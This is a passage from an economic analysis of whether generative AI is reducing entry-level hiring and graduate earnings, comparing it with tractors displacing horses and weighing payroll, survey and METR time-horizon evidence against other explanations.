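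The report's vacancy figures are closer to an early signal. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. The drop is small, and postings are an imperfect guide to hiring because employers can advertise jobs they don't fill.

RAISE US also has an interest in the question. It started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

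### What graduates earn

New graduates can lose income by ending up in different jobs, even if starting pay stays the same in every job exposed to generative AI. Payroll records sorted by occupation miss this. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring exposure by college major, based on which jobs each major's recent graduates usually took before generative AI spread and how exposed those jobs are. A graduate's measured exposure therefore doesn't depend on the job they actually get.

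*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), in the version the Census Bureau published in September, reports that initial employment of the most exposed new graduates is down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because some took work in lower-paying sectors. The drop in earnings is the closest parallel yet to the fall in the price of horses. It suggests that the market value of some new graduates has dropped while posted salaries for their intended jobs have held up.

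Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who want a job but aren't counted as unemployed makes the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

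Both results can be true. Graduates who take worse jobs lower average earnings without changing the unemployment rate, as one would expect early in a decline. But a small survey can miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant rise in unemployment is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, find the opposite of the payroll result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and find that real wage growth in exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Because their figures cover whole occupations, they would not show a fall in hiring of young workers. Their wage result is harder to accept, because the decline is largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, and they find none among top earners, although much of the work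 that language models do is well-paid office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find slower pay growth among people who stayed in exposed jobs, but the difference is small.

The Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* found no clear signal in enrollment, the counterpart of the stallion licenses. Students were not avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI, and graduates still went into the same few common occupations. Most students choose a subject once, with much less information than stallion owners had, so enrollment will probably react later than the licenses did.

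### Why the occupational totals look calm

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab track how fast the mix of occupations is changing, as others have for the past 140 years. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should be losing share of employment. The researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reported stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI came into wide use.

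Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer. Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the Yale researchers still found no major unemployment from AI and compared its effects to the early days of the internet.

These results rule out a large upheaval so far, but they are poor evidence about whether one has begun, because the occupational mix counts everyone in a job, and most of them got it years ago. Similarly, a count in 1925 would have found many horses on American farms, even though tractors had already begun to replace them.

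### Other explanations and how to test them

Hiring into jobs exposed to AI has weakened, but other changes that happened at about the same time as the spread of AI could also explain this. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to move jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by comparing occupations that differ in exposure to AI but are alike in some other respect. The table gives the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, for firms in the data since 2018.

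| Comparing occupations with a similar… | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Amount of remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Higher interest rates hit construction and similar work hardest, and those jobs have little exposure to AI, so adjusting for rates doesn't change the result. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of expensive credit on software firms.

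If firms were only correcting for overhiring, employment in exposed jobs should have fallen back to its old level relative to other jobs and stopped there. It returned to that level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference, so the correction in the technology industry can't fully explain the decline.

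The timing weakens the case that AI caused the fall in relative employment in exposed jobs. Relative employment in these jobs peaked in mid-2020 and fell 13 points by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That is about five points a year, and it has fallen at roughly the same rate since. The two periods may have different causes, though, because the earlier fall partly reflected the recovery of restaurants, shops and other less exposed work after the lockdowns.

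The Economist reports two studies that raise the same doubt. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that postings for exposed jobs fell as sharply for senior as for junior workers, and that the fall began before ChatGPT. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that the deterioration in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release. The result on senior workers conflicts with the payroll records, in which only young workers fell behind. The payroll records deserve more weight on this point because they count people whom firms actually hired, but they don't resolve the problem of timing.

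The evidence on offshoring is indirect. Jobs that people can do from home are the easiest to move abroad, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same gap among jobs that people can't, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to explain all of it. A better test would compare hiring in the countries that receive the work. If young people there are getting more of the same jobs, the work has moved, but if hiring has fallen there too, AI becomes a more likely cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines for young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain.

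Remote work could also reduce the hiring of beginners, since managers may be less willing to train people they rarely see. Using data from online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did the same with payroll records and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how much remote work an occupation offers.

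Adjusting for education matters most, because it halves the gap. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may think less of recent graduates. But AI is also best at what people learn from books and courses, so it should do the most damage in occupations with many graduates. Adjusting for education then removes some of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The 9-point gap is only weakly distinguishable from zero, and the 8-point gap that remains after all three adjustments is not distinguishable from zero. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* likewise concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to drive the weakness in young graduates' job market.

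The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude model by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks. Where they mostly work with the model, there was no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference. The difference could still reflect an older decline, since people may hand over routine office tasks that were already being automated.

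The fall in entry-level hiring seems real, and AI is probably responsible for some of it, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate of its share.

### METR's time horizons

The list of jobs that a tractor could do gave better warning than horse prices alone, because it measured the cause. For AI, the best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it completes half the time, so a model that succeeds at half of the two-hour tasks has a two-hour horizon.

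Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in the second half of 2027.

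The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would move the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

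A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. Half of its attempts at tasks of that length fail, and someone has to check which ones. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, which many jobs lack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

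In the new round of tests, METR also asked models to design evaluations that its own staff might use. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Fordson tractor was similarly limited, since it could plow but not weed.

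The horizons also don't measure adoption. Between July 2025 and June 2026 they grew roughly six- to eightfold, while the shortfall of young workers in the payroll records rose from 15 to 19 percent. Employers may be slow to reorganize their work around better models, or most of the shortfall may have other causes, and the horizons are consistent with both explanations.

Knowing how employers divide new spending between staff and machines would help show whether they are replacing people. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on customer service, with $9 million for staff and $1 million for software. The next year it spends $11 million, and $700,000 of the increase goes to AI. Machines then receive 70 percent of the new spending but only about 15 percent of the total. The 70 percent is comparable to tractors' share of new pulling power, which was the clearest signal in the horse market.

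None of the studies above measures machines' share of new spending. Anthropic's records are a partial substitute. They show which tasks people bring to its model, but not what an employer would otherwise have paid someone to do them.

### What to watch over the next few years

Several of the series are now updated often enough to follow. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* (2026) updates its payroll figures every month. It also covers occupations with little exposure to AI, such as home health aides, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has lately grown faster than that of older workers. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims, which would pick up layoffs if firms went beyond hiring less.

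| Series | Pattern that would point to a break | Pattern that would point to continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs | Stays low while other hiring recovers | Recovers along with other hiring |
| Exposed workers aged 26 to 34 | Fall behind as the young did | Keep pace with less exposed workers |
| Pay of people with a few years' experience | Stays flat although few people have it | Rises as they become scarce |
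| Graduates' earnings | Fall in more and more subjects | Recover as students change subjects |
| Machines' share of new spending on a task | Passes half in one occupation after another | Levels off, with people still needed to check and decide |
| Tasks that need judgment | AI models begin to do them well | AI models stay weak at them |

A general slump in hiring hurts beginners most, because they have no job to stay in. That explanation may soon be tested. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, sees growing evidence that the American labor market regained momentum in September. If hiring picks up but young people in exposed jobs are left out, the slump will become a weaker explanation for their difficulties, as high interest rates already have.

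In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have followed since 2018, employment of exposed workers aged 26 to 30 is about 5 points behind that of the least exposed, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the larger set of firms, followed since 2021, the gap is 7 points and statistically significant. Some of these workers were in the 22-to-25 age group in 2023.

The pay of experienced workers will take longer to judge, but it is the best way to tell a cycle from a lasting decline. People who predicted a horse shortage expected low breeding to make horses scarce and expensive again. Similarly, employers who hired few beginners in 2023 will find few people with five years' experience in 2028. If they still need such people, they will have to pay more for them, and higher pay should bring beginners back. If pay stays flat while experienced workers are scarce, demand for them has gone.

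Rising wages would not prove that past labor market patterns still held, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse. A forecaster who saw wages rising in 2028 would still need to know which tasks AI could not do and how quickly the number of those tasks was falling.
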